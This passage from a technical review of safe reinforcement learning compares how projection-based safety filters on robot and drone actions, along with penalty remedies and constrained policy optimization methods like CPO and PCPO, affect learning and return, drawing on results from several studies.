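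An experiment in a single state of a simulated quadrotor illustrates both problems. It used a critic trained on random actions to move a proposed action uphill for 50 steps. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, the proposal never entered the safe set, and even its projection would have missed the best action. With the filter in the policy, the proposal made no progress in the perpendicular direction.

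Kasaura and colleagues say that a careless mixture of the two designs is also common. It trains the critic on executed actions but takes the critic's gradient at the proposed action, so the policy follows a gradient extrapolated from the executed actions.

### Penalties for being corrected

The most common remedy with the filter in the environment is an intervention penalty. The learner receives

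$$r - w\,\lVert u - u^{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

instead of $r$, where $w$ is a weight that the engineer chooses. The plateau now slopes towards the safe set. In the first example, with $w = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, each step takes a fifth off $u_1$. The penalty fades as the proposal nears the boundary, so an exact gradient would bring $u_1$ as close to 0 as you like without crossing. A little smoothing in the critic is enough to carry it over, and then the slope of $Q$ takes it to −0.5. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including flights of a real quadrotor, in which penalties proportional to the correction often did better than constant penalties or none.

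The penalty changes the objective but not necessarily the best policy. For any policy that proposes unsafe actions, there is another that proposes the corrected actions directly. The second policy executes the same actions and incurs no penalty, so for any penalty weight, the highest penalised return equals the highest return inside the safe set.

That argument holds only if the policy is flexible enough to imitate the twin, and the one-parameter policy isn't. Its best choice was $\theta = 1$, which is unsafe in state A but harmless because of the filter. A penalty with $w = 1$ moves it to $\theta = 0.5$, and the machine loses 0.25 in state B for no gain in state A. A large network is far more flexible, but the same compromise can arise on a smaller scale. Randomised proposals are also a problem because some draws near a limit always land outside it, so the penalty pushes the policy away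 from the limit even if the best safe action lies on it.

With the filter in the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the gradient directions that $M$ removes. The usual remedy is to subtract the same squared distance directly from the policy's objective in each sampled state, which Markgraf and colleagues call a per-sample loss. This suits the problem because the vector from the executed action to the proposal points in one of the removed directions. But the loss only covers the current correction. If a safe action now leads to large corrections ten steps later, a penalty in the reward discourages that action, while the per-sample loss doesn't. The loss is also zero for every safe proposal, so it can bring an unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe set but no further.

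Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic to cover later corrections as well. A second network learns the discounted sum of future penalties, with the training target

$$w\,\lVert u - u^{\text{safe}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, Q_{\text{pen}}(x', u')$$

A second critic takes the proposed action as its input. The learner subtracts the slope of this critic from the projected gradient of the ordinary critic, so it pursues much the same objective as it would with an intervention penalty in the environment. This method requires training the second critic, and its stability depends on the weight $w$. On the quadrotor, only the larger weights made training stable and reduced the number of corrections, while a navigation task needed a small weight.

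### Steps that stay inside the set

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, stop differentiating the projection altogether. Their method builds on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which maximises a function over a convex set by stepping towards points of that set. For each sampled state, it projects the proposal and takes the critic's slope at the executed action. It then finds the safe action $c$ that lies furthest in the direction of that slope, and sets a target a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

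$$\tilde u = u^{\text{safe}} + \alpha\,(c - u^{\text{safe}})$$

The target is always safe because the set is convex. The network then takes one gradient step to reduce the squared distance between its proposal and the target.

This method needs a bounded safe set, so in the first example let $u_1$ lie between −1 and 0 and $u_2$ between −1 and 1. The slope at (0, 0.5) is (−1, −1), and the safe action furthest in that direction is (−1, −1). With $\alpha = 0.1$ the target is (−0.1, 0.35). The network proposed (1, 0.5), so training it toward this target clearly pushes $u_1$ down. This is about as close as a network can get to storing the projected action.

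However, the learner no longer follows the gradient of the return. In the two-state example, the target in state A is 0, which pulls $\theta$ below 1 much as a penalty does. For policies stored as tables, with one action per state, Lin and colleagues prove that the return never falls from one iteration to the next and that the policy converges to a stationary point, if $Q$ is exact and the rewards and transitions are smooth. They do not prove this for networks.

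Their experiments provide direct evidence of the vanishing gradient. In a simulated bike-sharing system with 150 bikes and five stations, they measured the gradient on both sides of a differentiable projection layer. The gradient was never zero at the executed actions, but it was close to zero at the proposed actions for most of training, and the learner with this layer made almost no progress. On a simulated running robot with a limit on total power, the Frank–Wolfe method had an average return of 6,513 over five runs, compared with 1,399 for the learner with the projection layer and 2,747 for one that projected its actions without differentiating through the projection.

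Much of Frank–Wolfe's advantage in the last comparison may come from avoiding a mistake in the baseline. Lin and colleagues explain that the plain projected learner's critic was trained on executed actions, while its policy mostly used the critic's slopes at unsafe proposals, which is the careless mixture described above. When Kasaura and colleagues trained the critic on proposed actions instead, this simple learner performed comparably to the specialised algorithms.

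### Maps without aliasing

A learner that adapts to its filter doesn't particularly need the closest safe action, so engineers can choose a map that is easier to learn through. One option, which Kasaura and colleagues call α-projection, moves an unsafe proposal in a straight line towards a central point of the safe set until it becomes safe. Moving a proposal sideways now changes the executed action, but unsafe proposals on the same ray from the centre still lead to the same action. In the bounded version of the example, with the centre at (−0.5, 0), the proposals (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) both lead to (0, 0), so a learner that arrives there still gets stuck 0.25 short.

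Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, avoid this with a "ray mask", which shrinks the entire range of possible actions into the safe set:

$$u^{\text{safe}} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(u)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(u)}\,(u - c)$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the safe set, and the two $\lambda$ are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $u$, to the edges of the safe set and the full range. If both controls can range from −1 to 1, the proposal (1, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.17) and (0.5, 0) becomes (−0.17, 0). The slope for $u_1$ at (1, 0.5) is −1/3 instead of zero. Because the map is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, it creates no plateaus or peaks that $Q$ didn't already have inside the safe set. Every safe action remains available, so the best attainable return is unchanged.

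The ray mask changes safe proposals as well as unsafe ones. For example, it would turn (0, 0) into (−0.33, 0). It therefore isn't a safety filter in the sense used so far, and an engineer couldn't put it behind a controller trained elsewhere. It also needs the centre of the safe set and the distance to its edge in every direction, and computing these can require a convex optimisation at each step.

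*Radial squashing*, a similar map from Kasaura and colleagues, accepts proposals of any size and compresses them with a hyperbolic tangent. Its slope is never exactly zero, but for a proposal three times as far from the centre as the boundary, only about 1% of the slope along the ray remains. Stolz and colleagues also try cutting off the policy's probability distribution at the edge of the safe set and rescaling the rest. The rescaling factor depends on $\theta$, but they omit its gradient because it is too hard to compute, which reintroduces a bias. On four tasks, learners with any of their masks learned faster and ended with higher rewards than an unmasked learner. They also compared the masked learners with one whose unsafe actions were replaced at random, but not with one that used the closest safe action.

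### The comparison on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested the two designs and the penalty-based remedies on four simulated tasks:

- balancing a pendulum
- holding a quadrotor at a fixed point in a vertical plane
- steering a point mass to a goal past three obstacles
- running a building's battery and heat pump, to keep the temperature near a set point at low electricity cost

They used A2C and TD3, a deterministic actor-critic method. They trained each combination seven times and tested each trained policy with ten random seeds. They tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 for every remedy and tuned the other settings on learners without a filter. The table shows average undiscounted returns for TD3. Results with a remedy use the best of the four weights.

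| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter in the policy was clearly worse on every task but the pendulum, and several of its training runs never converged. This fits the argument that an imperfect critic, unlike an exact $M$, softens the effect of aliasing. With a remedy, the same design had the highest return on three tasks and nearly the highest on the quadrotor. The penalty critic did better than the per-sample loss except in navigation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this exception to the best safe action in navigation usually being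 on the boundary, so the per-sample loss moves the proposal far enough.

The intervention penalty in the environment was less useful than its popularity suggests. It clearly helped on the quadrotor, where a weight of 2 cut corrections per episode from 194 to 46. On the pendulum and in the building, it lowered the return at every weight. The pendulum learner trained without a penalty hardly ever needed correcting after training, so the penalty had few corrections to remove, yet a weight of 2 lowered the return to −45.5.

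The differences between these averages are often smaller than the standard deviations, and choosing the best of four weights after seeing the returns makes every remedy look better than it is. However, in significance tests by Markgraf and colleagues, at least one of the two remedies for the filter in the policy was always on a par with the penalised environment or better.

For A2C, the two designs had identical returns without a remedy, as the theory requires.

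| Task | No remedy | Penalty in the environment | Per-sample loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 | −7.1 |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.3 | −58.6 |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 | −24.8 |
| Building | −14.1 | −13.4 | not usable |

(The published figures for the per-sample loss in the building repeat those for TD3 to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.)

A2C's gradient is unbiased, but on the pendulum the learner still failed badly without a remedy, and the filter had to correct it 170 times per episode. Adding a per-sample loss on the policy's mean fixed this at all four loss weights. So removing the bias was not enough, and the learner also needed a signal pointing back to the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues write that penalties usually outperform the per-sample loss for this kind of method, but their pendulum results show the reverse by a wide margin.

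In navigation, every remedy made A2C worse. With a penalty weight of 2, its return fell to −56.1, and corrections per episode rose from 57 to 100, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. A squared penalty is tiny for small corrections, so the learner may have been taking many actions just outside the safe set. The penalty may also have outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

Nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks, but we can put a lower bound on some of the losses. All controllers for a task share the same safe set, so the constraint and the size of the set can't explain the differences between them. In navigation, TD3 with the filter in the policy and no remedy had a return 32 lower than plain A2C. It therefore lost at least that much to the projection, to slow learning or to weaknesses of TD3 unrelated to the filter. On the quadrotor, its return was 23.5 lower than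 that of the best TD3 variant, which used the same learning algorithm.

Differentiating through the projection also takes time. Over 10,000 training steps of TD3, putting the filter in the policy instead of the environment multiplied computing time by 3.6 in navigation, 6 on the pendulum and about 12 on the other two tasks. In navigation, the solver only has to check that a single action lies in a known set, while on the other three tasks it has to check that a whole set of possible next states fits inside the invariant set.

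Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs after equal numbers of training steps, which is fair for a real robot because every step takes time and causes wear. In a fast simulator, an engineer who put the filter in the environment could run up to twelve times as many steps in the same computing time, and the ranking might change.

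## How much return do projected learners lose in experiments?

Measuring how a safety filter affects return requires comparing filtered learners with unfiltered ones, not only with each other. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) made this comparison on a simulated quadrotor in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained some controllers with a safety filter and some without, then flew each one with and without the filter.

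### A drone with the filter on and off

The drone had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds. Its state had 12 variables, and its action was the thrust of the four rotors. At each of 250 steps the reward was $\exp(-2e^2)$, where $e$ is the distance from the path in metres, so the highest possible return is 250. The position limits cut 5% off the path's extent, and other limits applied to speed, tilt and rotation. A predictive filter, planning 20 steps ahead, made the smallest correction to the action that kept the drone within all these limits.

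All controllers learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method for training stochastic policies in small updates. Those trained without the filter lost a constant $\beta$ from their reward at each step that broke a limit. Those trained with it had an intervention penalty of weight $\alpha$ instead, and their episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. Each setting had five training runs, tested from the same 100 starting states. The table shows averages, and its returns exclude the penalties.

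| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Input change, filter on | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, $\beta = 0$ | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, $\beta = 0.01$ | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, $\beta = 0.1$ | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, $\beta = 1$ | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
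| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The best return is 229.0 without a filter and 214.1 with one, which is 6.5% lower. Every controller broke the limits without the filter and none did with it, so the gap of 14.9 includes the losses from the constraint, from a small safe set and from the projection. Together these losses can't exceed 35.9, the difference between 214.1 and a perfect score, and part of that difference is unavoidable because many flights started away from the path.

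The position limits explain little of the loss. A drone flying along them stays within about 12 cm of the path and still earns over 97% of the reward. The limits on speed, tilt and rotation probably matter more.

Switching the filter on after training lowered the return of the $\beta = 0$ controller from 222.1 to 200.2. The best controller trained with the filter did 6.9% better than that, but the $\beta = 0$ controller is an easy baseline to beat because its training included no information about the limits. A controller trained with a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and no filter reached 210.3 when the filter was switched on afterward. Training with the filter improved on that by only 1.8%, about a quarter of the standard deviation of either result. This comparison is fairly even, since both groups had four penalty weights to choose from.

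The penalty recovered nearly three quarters as much as training with the filter did, but the learner broke a limit in two thirds of all training steps, which rules the method out on most real machines. With the filter, violations still occurred in 0.2% of steps because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let it relax the limits slightly when it could not otherwise find a plan.

### Chattering

The input change in the table measures how jerky the control was. For executed actions $u_k$ and a time step $\delta t$, it is

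$$\sqrt{\sum_k \left\lVert \frac{u_k - u_{k-1}}{\delta t} \right\rVert^2}$$

A high value is typical of chattering, which happens when a policy keeps commanding moves past a limit and the filter keeps overriding it. Suppose the path runs 5 cm beyond a position limit. A policy trained without the filter tilts the drone hard towards the path. Near the limit, the filter tilts it back to slow it down. Once the drone is slow enough to tilt forward safely, the filter lets the next command through, and the cycle repeats several times a second. The flight stays safe, but the drone tracks the path badly and its motors wear out.

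Training with the filter exposes the learner to this cycle. If the policy pushes at the limit, the drone brakes and wobbles, which lowers its return, so a gentler policy can get a higher return. Action aliasing can weaken this incentive, and an intervention penalty strengthens it. In the table, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 100 cuts the input change from 9.4 to 3.0.

Penalties for violations also reduce the input change. With $\beta = 1$ and no filter in training, it was 3.2, almost the lowest value. Much of the smoothness therefore seems to come from keeping the policy away from the limits, however this is done. The heaviest penalties of both kinds also reduced the return. At $\alpha = 10$, however, the learner had a slightly higher return than the best controller trained without the filter and a 19% lower input change, so some of the smoothing came without a loss of return.

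A filter can also be designed to chatter less. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' predictive filter compares the first two actions of its plan, instead of only the first, with those it expects the controller to propose, so it can begin a correction earlier. They used it in all test flights, and it reduced chattering for every controller.

Other simulations show the same problem. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022), a quadrotor trained with the projection flew a smoother path than one that received it only after training. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a worse outcome for an aircraft in which a learned component corrects the tracking error of a conventional controller. Each intervention by the filter adds to that error, so the learned component corrects more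 strongly, until its parameters reach their bounds and the aircraft may become less stable. The remedy was to include the filter's interventions in the reference behaviour from which the controller computes the error, so that the learned component no longer compensates for them.

### On real hardware

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. They trained the controllers in a detailed simulator and then flew each one five times, always with the filter on. The drone had to complete a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. It received commands for the desired roll and pitch 25 times a second. The highest possible return was 375.

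| Training | Return | Input change |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, $\beta = 0$ | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, $\beta = 1$ | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 305.5 | 154.0 |

Training with the filter raised the return by 20% compared with the controller that had no information about the limits, and by 1.4% compared with the one that had a violation penalty. No controller trained with the filter beat the penalised one on both return and input change. At $\alpha = 1$ the input change was 39% higher, and at $\alpha = 10$ the return was 2% lower.

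The commands were very jerky in every case. Roll and pitch could each range from −0.25 to 0.25 radians, so if both had jumped from one extreme to the other at every step, the input change would have been about 342. The controller trained without filter or penalty reached 69% of that. Even the controller with the highest return reached 58%, so control was still very jerky after training with the filter.

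The 20% gain is larger than any gain in the simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the filter had to be more cautious on the real drone, so flying with it differed more from flying without it. The model of the real drone was much less accurate. The largest prediction error they observed was 0.127, but they gave the filter a bound of 0.052 (the mean error plus three standard deviations) because they considered the larger errors outliers. The filter's guarantee doesn't cover those outliers, and a bound that covered them would probably have lowered the returns.

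Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, tested projection on a simpler device, a nonlinear laboratory rig with one degree of freedom. They used a predictive model to compute in advance which combinations of state and action allow the constraints to be met, then projected the learner's actions onto this set during and after training. They reported safe exploration and stable convergence, which is evidence that the method runs on hardware. These findings don't measure the loss of return, because a stable policy could still have a much lower return than the best safe one.

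### Projection against other filters

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared projection with two alternatives. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe action or a fixed recovery action. Action masking lets the learner choose only from safe actions. For continuous controls, the paper's version scales the full range of actions down to a box inside the safe set.

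The experiments used a pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, each of which had to stay near a fixed resting point. The five learners were TD3, SAC, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network. Each combination had ten training runs, of 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All the filters used the same verified set of safe states. The filtered learners had no violations, while the unfiltered ones still had some after training converged.

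On the quadrotor, averaged over the five learners, random replacement had a higher return than projection or masking and intervened much less often. Projection did particularly badly when the learner stored its proposals without a penalty. With a constant penalty for each unsafe proposal, both projection and replacement had higher returns than the average unfiltered learner and intervened least often.

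That average is a lenient standard, though, because TD3 converged much faster than the other unfiltered learners, which pull the average down. A filtered learner can beat the average and still do worse than the best unfiltered one.

Krasowski and colleagues say the interventions are frequent because projection usually picks an action on the boundary of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. If the learner proposes several unsafe actions in a row, the safe set can shrink quickly, and almost any proposal then needs correction. A random safe action tends to leave more safe actions available. They suggest projecting to a point inside the set, at a distance from the boundary that the system learns.

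Small rounding errors also sometimes left their projection solver without a solution, so the system had to reuse an earlier one or switch to a recovery controller. They advise against projection unless engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller to build it from.

This advice may be too general for the evidence, because the ranking comes mostly from one task and depends on which action the learner stores. Storing the executed action improved projection on average but made replacement worse, and it worked badly for PPO, which needs data from its current policy. For PPO with discrete actions on the pendulum, the projected learner that stored executed actions had an average reward of −0.52 after training and needed a correction in 28% of steps. When it stored its proposed actions instead, its average reward was −0.15 and it needed a correction in 3% of steps. The unfiltered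 learner's average reward was −0.08. The penalty also sometimes lowered the return on the four tasks of Markgraf and colleagues.

### An arm with limited torque

In the benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues, limited and unlimited learners can be compared directly on one of the four robots, a simulated arm with two joints. The limits are on torque and power rather than collisions, but the projection works the same way. Training lasted 300,000 steps, with ten runs per setting. The table shows average returns when the learner stores its proposed actions and is not penalized for corrections.

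| Limit | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the normal range of each joint | 17.57 | 18.61 |
| Torque | 17.81 | 18.84 |
| Torque, varying with the angle of the arm | 15.95 | 18.19 |
| Power, at most 0.3 | 18.17 | 18.78 |
| Power, at most 1 | 17.32 | 18.30 |
| Power, at most 3 | 17.32 | 18.51 |
| Positive power only, at most 1 | 17.58 | 18.29 |

The standard errors are mostly between 0.3 and 0.4, so many of these differences may be noise. SAC lost at most 2.3% under any limit. TD3 lost 9.2% under the angle-dependent limit, but with a penalty for violating that limit its return rose to 18.53, higher than without any limit.

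With the same penalty, TD3's return was 19.70 under the ordinary torque limit, 12% above the unlimited learner's 17.57. The limit is severe, allowing a single joint at most 22% of its full torque. The unlimited learner could have made the same movements, so its best possible return is at least 19.70, and it fell at least 2.1 short of its best because it learned poorly. Any loss measured against 17.57 is therefore too small by at least 2.1.

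The way the learner handled the projection affected its return far more than the limit itself did. Under the ordinary torque limit, TD3 had a return of −4.65 with the careless mixture of the two designs and 17.81 when the critic learned from proposals. On a simulated walking robot with limits on both power and torque, the returns were 856 with the mixture and 3,959 when the critic learned from proposals.

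Kasaura and colleagues cut the number of samples per update to 16 for comparisons on the larger robots because differentiating through the projection was so slow. With this setting, TD3 with a penalty had a return of 7,306 on a simulated running robot when the projection was inside the policy and 6,787 when it was in the environment. The standard errors are above 350, so this difference is not clear evidence for either design.

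### Why a filter can raise the return

A filter can help a learner find a good policy in limited time, even though it can't improve the best policy available. If a drone crashes one second into a five-second episode, it collects no data about the rest of the path. Early in training, this may happen in almost every episode. A filter keeps the drone flying, so the learner gets experience of the whole task from the start of training.

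The filter also gives the learner a smaller range of actions to explore. Krasowski and colleagues found that filtered learners had higher returns than unfiltered ones at the start of training and converged at a similar speed or faster. They think the smaller range is one reason. Oh and colleagues give much the same explanation for their filtered learners' faster progress in Safety Gymnasium. But Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that an unfiltered learner may sometimes benefit from unsafe actions, which can teach it how the system behaves.

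Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested each training change separately and in combination, and found that starting the learner in safe states significantly improved both the speed of learning and the final return. An engineer could choose safe starts and then let the learner act without a filter, so some of the advantage in their main comparison may come from better starting states rather than from projection.

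Their learners with filtered actions and safe starts needed 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200 as a learner with neither. Each step took about five times as long to compute with the filter, so the filter did not save computing time in that simulator. In the more detailed simulator used for the real drone, a step took only about 14% longer.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, the filter sped up learning only in comparison with a penalty for violations. The filtered learner and one that ignored the constraints both converged after 400,000 steps. A third learner, with the penalty and no filter, needed 2 million steps, five times as many, and still broke the constraints.

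### What makes these comparisons misleading

An unfiltered learner keeps any reward it earns by breaking the limits. Testing the same controller with the filter on removes this advantage but puts the controller at a disadvantage, because it never learned to work with the filter. In the drone simulation, training with the filter shows a 6.5% loss against the controller tested without the filter and a 1.8% gain against the same controller tested with it.

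The rule for ending an episode can matter even more. Suppose an unfiltered drone earns a reward of 1 at every step of a 250-step flight but briefly crosses a limit after step 50, while a filtered drone earns a return of 214. If the episode continues after the violation, the unfiltered drone's return is 250, and the filtered drone's is 14% lower. If the violation ends the episode, the unfiltered drone's return is 50, and the filtered drone's is about four times as high. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let episodes continue because stopping them prevented the unfiltered learners from converging, whereas Oh and colleagues ended them at a violation.

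Settings such as the learning rate can also favour one learner over another. Kasaura and colleagues took theirs from a public collection that other users had tuned for each robot, presumably without the extra limits, which probably puts the projected learners at a disadvantage. Even shared settings can do this. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares three learners on heating and ventilation, one that projects its actions and two that have the service requirements built into their reward. All three use the default settings of one software library, which may suit one of them better than another. The projection in that study also isn't a strict safety filter, because it executes the original action whenever no action satisfies the limits.

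Reporting only the best of several penalty weights favours the projected learner, and reporting only the best result during training has a similar effect. Kasaura and colleagues tested each learner every 5,000 steps and kept its best version, which raises all the reported returns, especially those of erratic learners. An engineer who uses the final policy instead could get a much worse one.

Many tasks, including Krasowski and colleagues' hovering quadrotor, reward the same behaviour that safety requires. A small loss of return on such tasks is weak evidence that the loss would be small for a racing drone, whose fastest line may run along the edge of the safe set.

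The table gives the main differences, with percentages calculated from average returns. A minus sign means the projected or filtered learner did worse than the alternative.

| Study and task | Comparison | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, simulated drone | Best controller with the filter against best without it, which broke the limits | −6.5% |
| Same task | Filter during training against filter added later, no violation penalty | +6.9% |
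| Same task | Filter during training against filter added later, best violation penalty | +1.8% |
| Same study, real drone | Filter during training against filter added later, no violation penalty | +20% |
| Same drone | Filter during training against filter added later, with violation penalty | +1.4% |
| Kasaura and colleagues, robot arm, SAC | Projection onto torque or power limits against no such limits | −2.3% to +1.2% |
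| Same arm, TD3 | Projection onto torque or power limits against no such limits | −9.2% to +3.4% |
| Krasowski and colleagues, simulated quadrotor | Projection against random replacement, no penalty | Negative, shown only as curves |
| Same quadrotor | Projection with a penalty against the average unfiltered learner | Positive, shown only as curves |
| Oh and colleagues, simulated car | Rollout-based filter against no filter, with episodes ending at a violation | About zero on Goal, positive on Circle |
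| *FAITH*, point mass on a line | Learner behind an exact filter against the best safe controller | −0.01% |

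## What is lost when each policy update is projected onto a limit on expected cost?

Projection can also correct the policy itself once per update. Most such methods limit average cost instead of enforcing strict safety, and this changes which policy counts as best.

### A budget for average cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner looks for the policy with the highest return $J(\pi)$ among those whose expected discounted cost $J_C(\pi)$ is within the limit $d$. The cost $c$ is often 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

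The warehouse robot had a direct route over a weak floor and a safe route worth 7.29. Suppose the floor gives way in one crossing out of ten, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run without a reward. The direct route is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 on average. Strict safety rules this route out. With a limit of 0.01 on expected undiscounted cost, the robot can take the direct route in one run out of ten, for an average return of 7.37. The constraint then lowers the average return by 0.73 instead of 0.81, but one run in a hundred ends with the robot falling through the floor.

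A limit on expected cost therefore permits individual violations, both during and after training. A learner that used exactly this budget throughout 10,000 training runs would break the floor about 100 times without exceeding its limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter. These methods subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and raise that multiple while the policy is over budget. Until the multiple settles, they can also exceed the limit on expected cost itself.

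### Respecting the limit within the step

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every policy during training to stay within the budget, and developed a method for this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO). The difficulty is that the learner only has data from its current policy, $\pi_k$, and has to predict the return and cost of a new one. If both policies visited the same states equally often, the change in expected cost would be the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by $1-\gamma$. (The cost advantage $A_C$ is how much more cost an action leads to than the current policy's average in that state.) In reality the states shift a little, so the prediction is only reliable close to $\pi_k$. CPO therefore solves

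$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,u)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(x,u)\right]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

with states from the old policy and actions from the new one. $\bar D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over states. The policies within $\delta$ form the trust region.

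A neural network has too many parameters to solve this exactly, so CPO uses straight-line approximations for reward and cost and a quadratic one for the divergence. For a change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the problem becomes

$$\max_\Delta\ g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top \Delta + b \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward, $a$ is the gradient of the cost, and $b = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the amount by which the current policy's expected cost exceeds the limit $d$, which is negative if the cost is below the limit. The Fisher information matrix $H$ converts a change in parameters into a change in behaviour. Because the approximations can be wrong, CPO then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet both conditions.

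### Stepping first and projecting afterwards

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO), split the update in two. The learner first takes the best step within the trust region as though there were no cost limit, which is an existing method called trust region policy optimization (TRPO). It then moves to the nearest policy within the linearised limit. Together the two steps have a closed form:

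$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta H^{-1} g - \max\left(0,\ \frac{\eta\, a^\top H^{-1} g + b}{a^\top L^{-1} a}\right) L^{-1} a, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}$$

The term $\eta H^{-1} g$ is the reward step. The last term removes the predicted excess cost after that step, which is the numerator of the fraction. This is the formula that Dalal and colleagues use for actions, applied to parameters. The matrix $L$ determines what the projection minimizes, which is the change in the policy's behaviour, measured by KL divergence, when $L = H$, and the Euclidean distance between parameters when $L = I$, the identity matrix.

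Suppose a policy has two parameters, both currently 0, and the reward gradient is (0.6, 0.8). An update can have length at most 1 ($H = I$ and $\delta = \frac{1}{2}$), and the cost limit keeps the second parameter at or below 0.3. The reward step moves the policy to (0.6, 0.8), and the projection then moves it to (0.6, 0.3). The predicted gain in reward is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

CPO applies both limits at once. It sets the second parameter to 0.3 and uses the remaining step length on the first, which gives $\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.954$. The gain at (0.954, 0.3) is 0.81. A step without the cost limit would gain 1.00, so the cost limit reduces the gain by 0.19 and the projection reduces it by another 0.21.

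The projected update falls short because its length is only 0.67, which leaves a third of the permitted length unused. A reward step of length 1.59, followed by the same projection, would land exactly on CPO's solution. In general, with a single active limit and KL projection, both methods' updates from the same starting point can be produced by a reward step of some length followed by the projection, and PCPO's update is shorter.

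### Why the shortfall need not last

The projected update is only shorter, so later updates can make up the difference. Suppose the return is $-0.1$ times the squared distance from the point (3, 4), which gives the same starting gradient of (0.6, 0.8). The best policy within the limit is then (3, 0.3). CPO's update brings the first parameter to 2.95 in three steps, then needs shorter steps to finish. Step-then-project reaches 1.59 after three updates, 2.84 after ten and 2.99 after twenty. It learns more slowly, but the projection causes no loss in final return.

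This works because the update stops only where the projection cancels the whole reward step. Yang and colleagues show that with KL projection, this requires $g$ to point in the same direction as $a$, so any small change that raises the reward also raises the cost. The best policy on the limit satisfies the same condition. With Euclidean projection, they show that $H^{-1}g$ must point along $a$ instead, which can happen at a different policy.

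In the example, let $H$ have 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so that the effects of the two parameters on behaviour overlap. KL projection still ends at (3, 0.3). Euclidean projection stops at (1.15, 0.3), where the return is 0.34 lower, and more training doesn't help. As with actions, whether projection causes a permanent loss depends on the measure of distance.

KL projection doesn't guarantee the best policy either, because a policy can meet the stopping condition without being the best. Yang and colleagues give an example with a non-concave reward in which the KL version gets stuck while the Euclidean version keeps finding higher rewards.

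### When the policy is already over budget

Estimation errors can push a policy over its cost limit. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO temporarily disregards reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest. PCPO still takes its usual reward step and then projects the result onto the constraint set, even if this moves the policy outside the trust region.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) offers a third option, for tasks with a cost limit of zero. Each update only has to achieve a chosen fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and it uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. With a fraction of 1, the method is the same as CPO.

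Suppose the policy in the example starts at (0, 1.5), which is 1.2 over the limit, with the gradient fixed at (0.6, 0.8).

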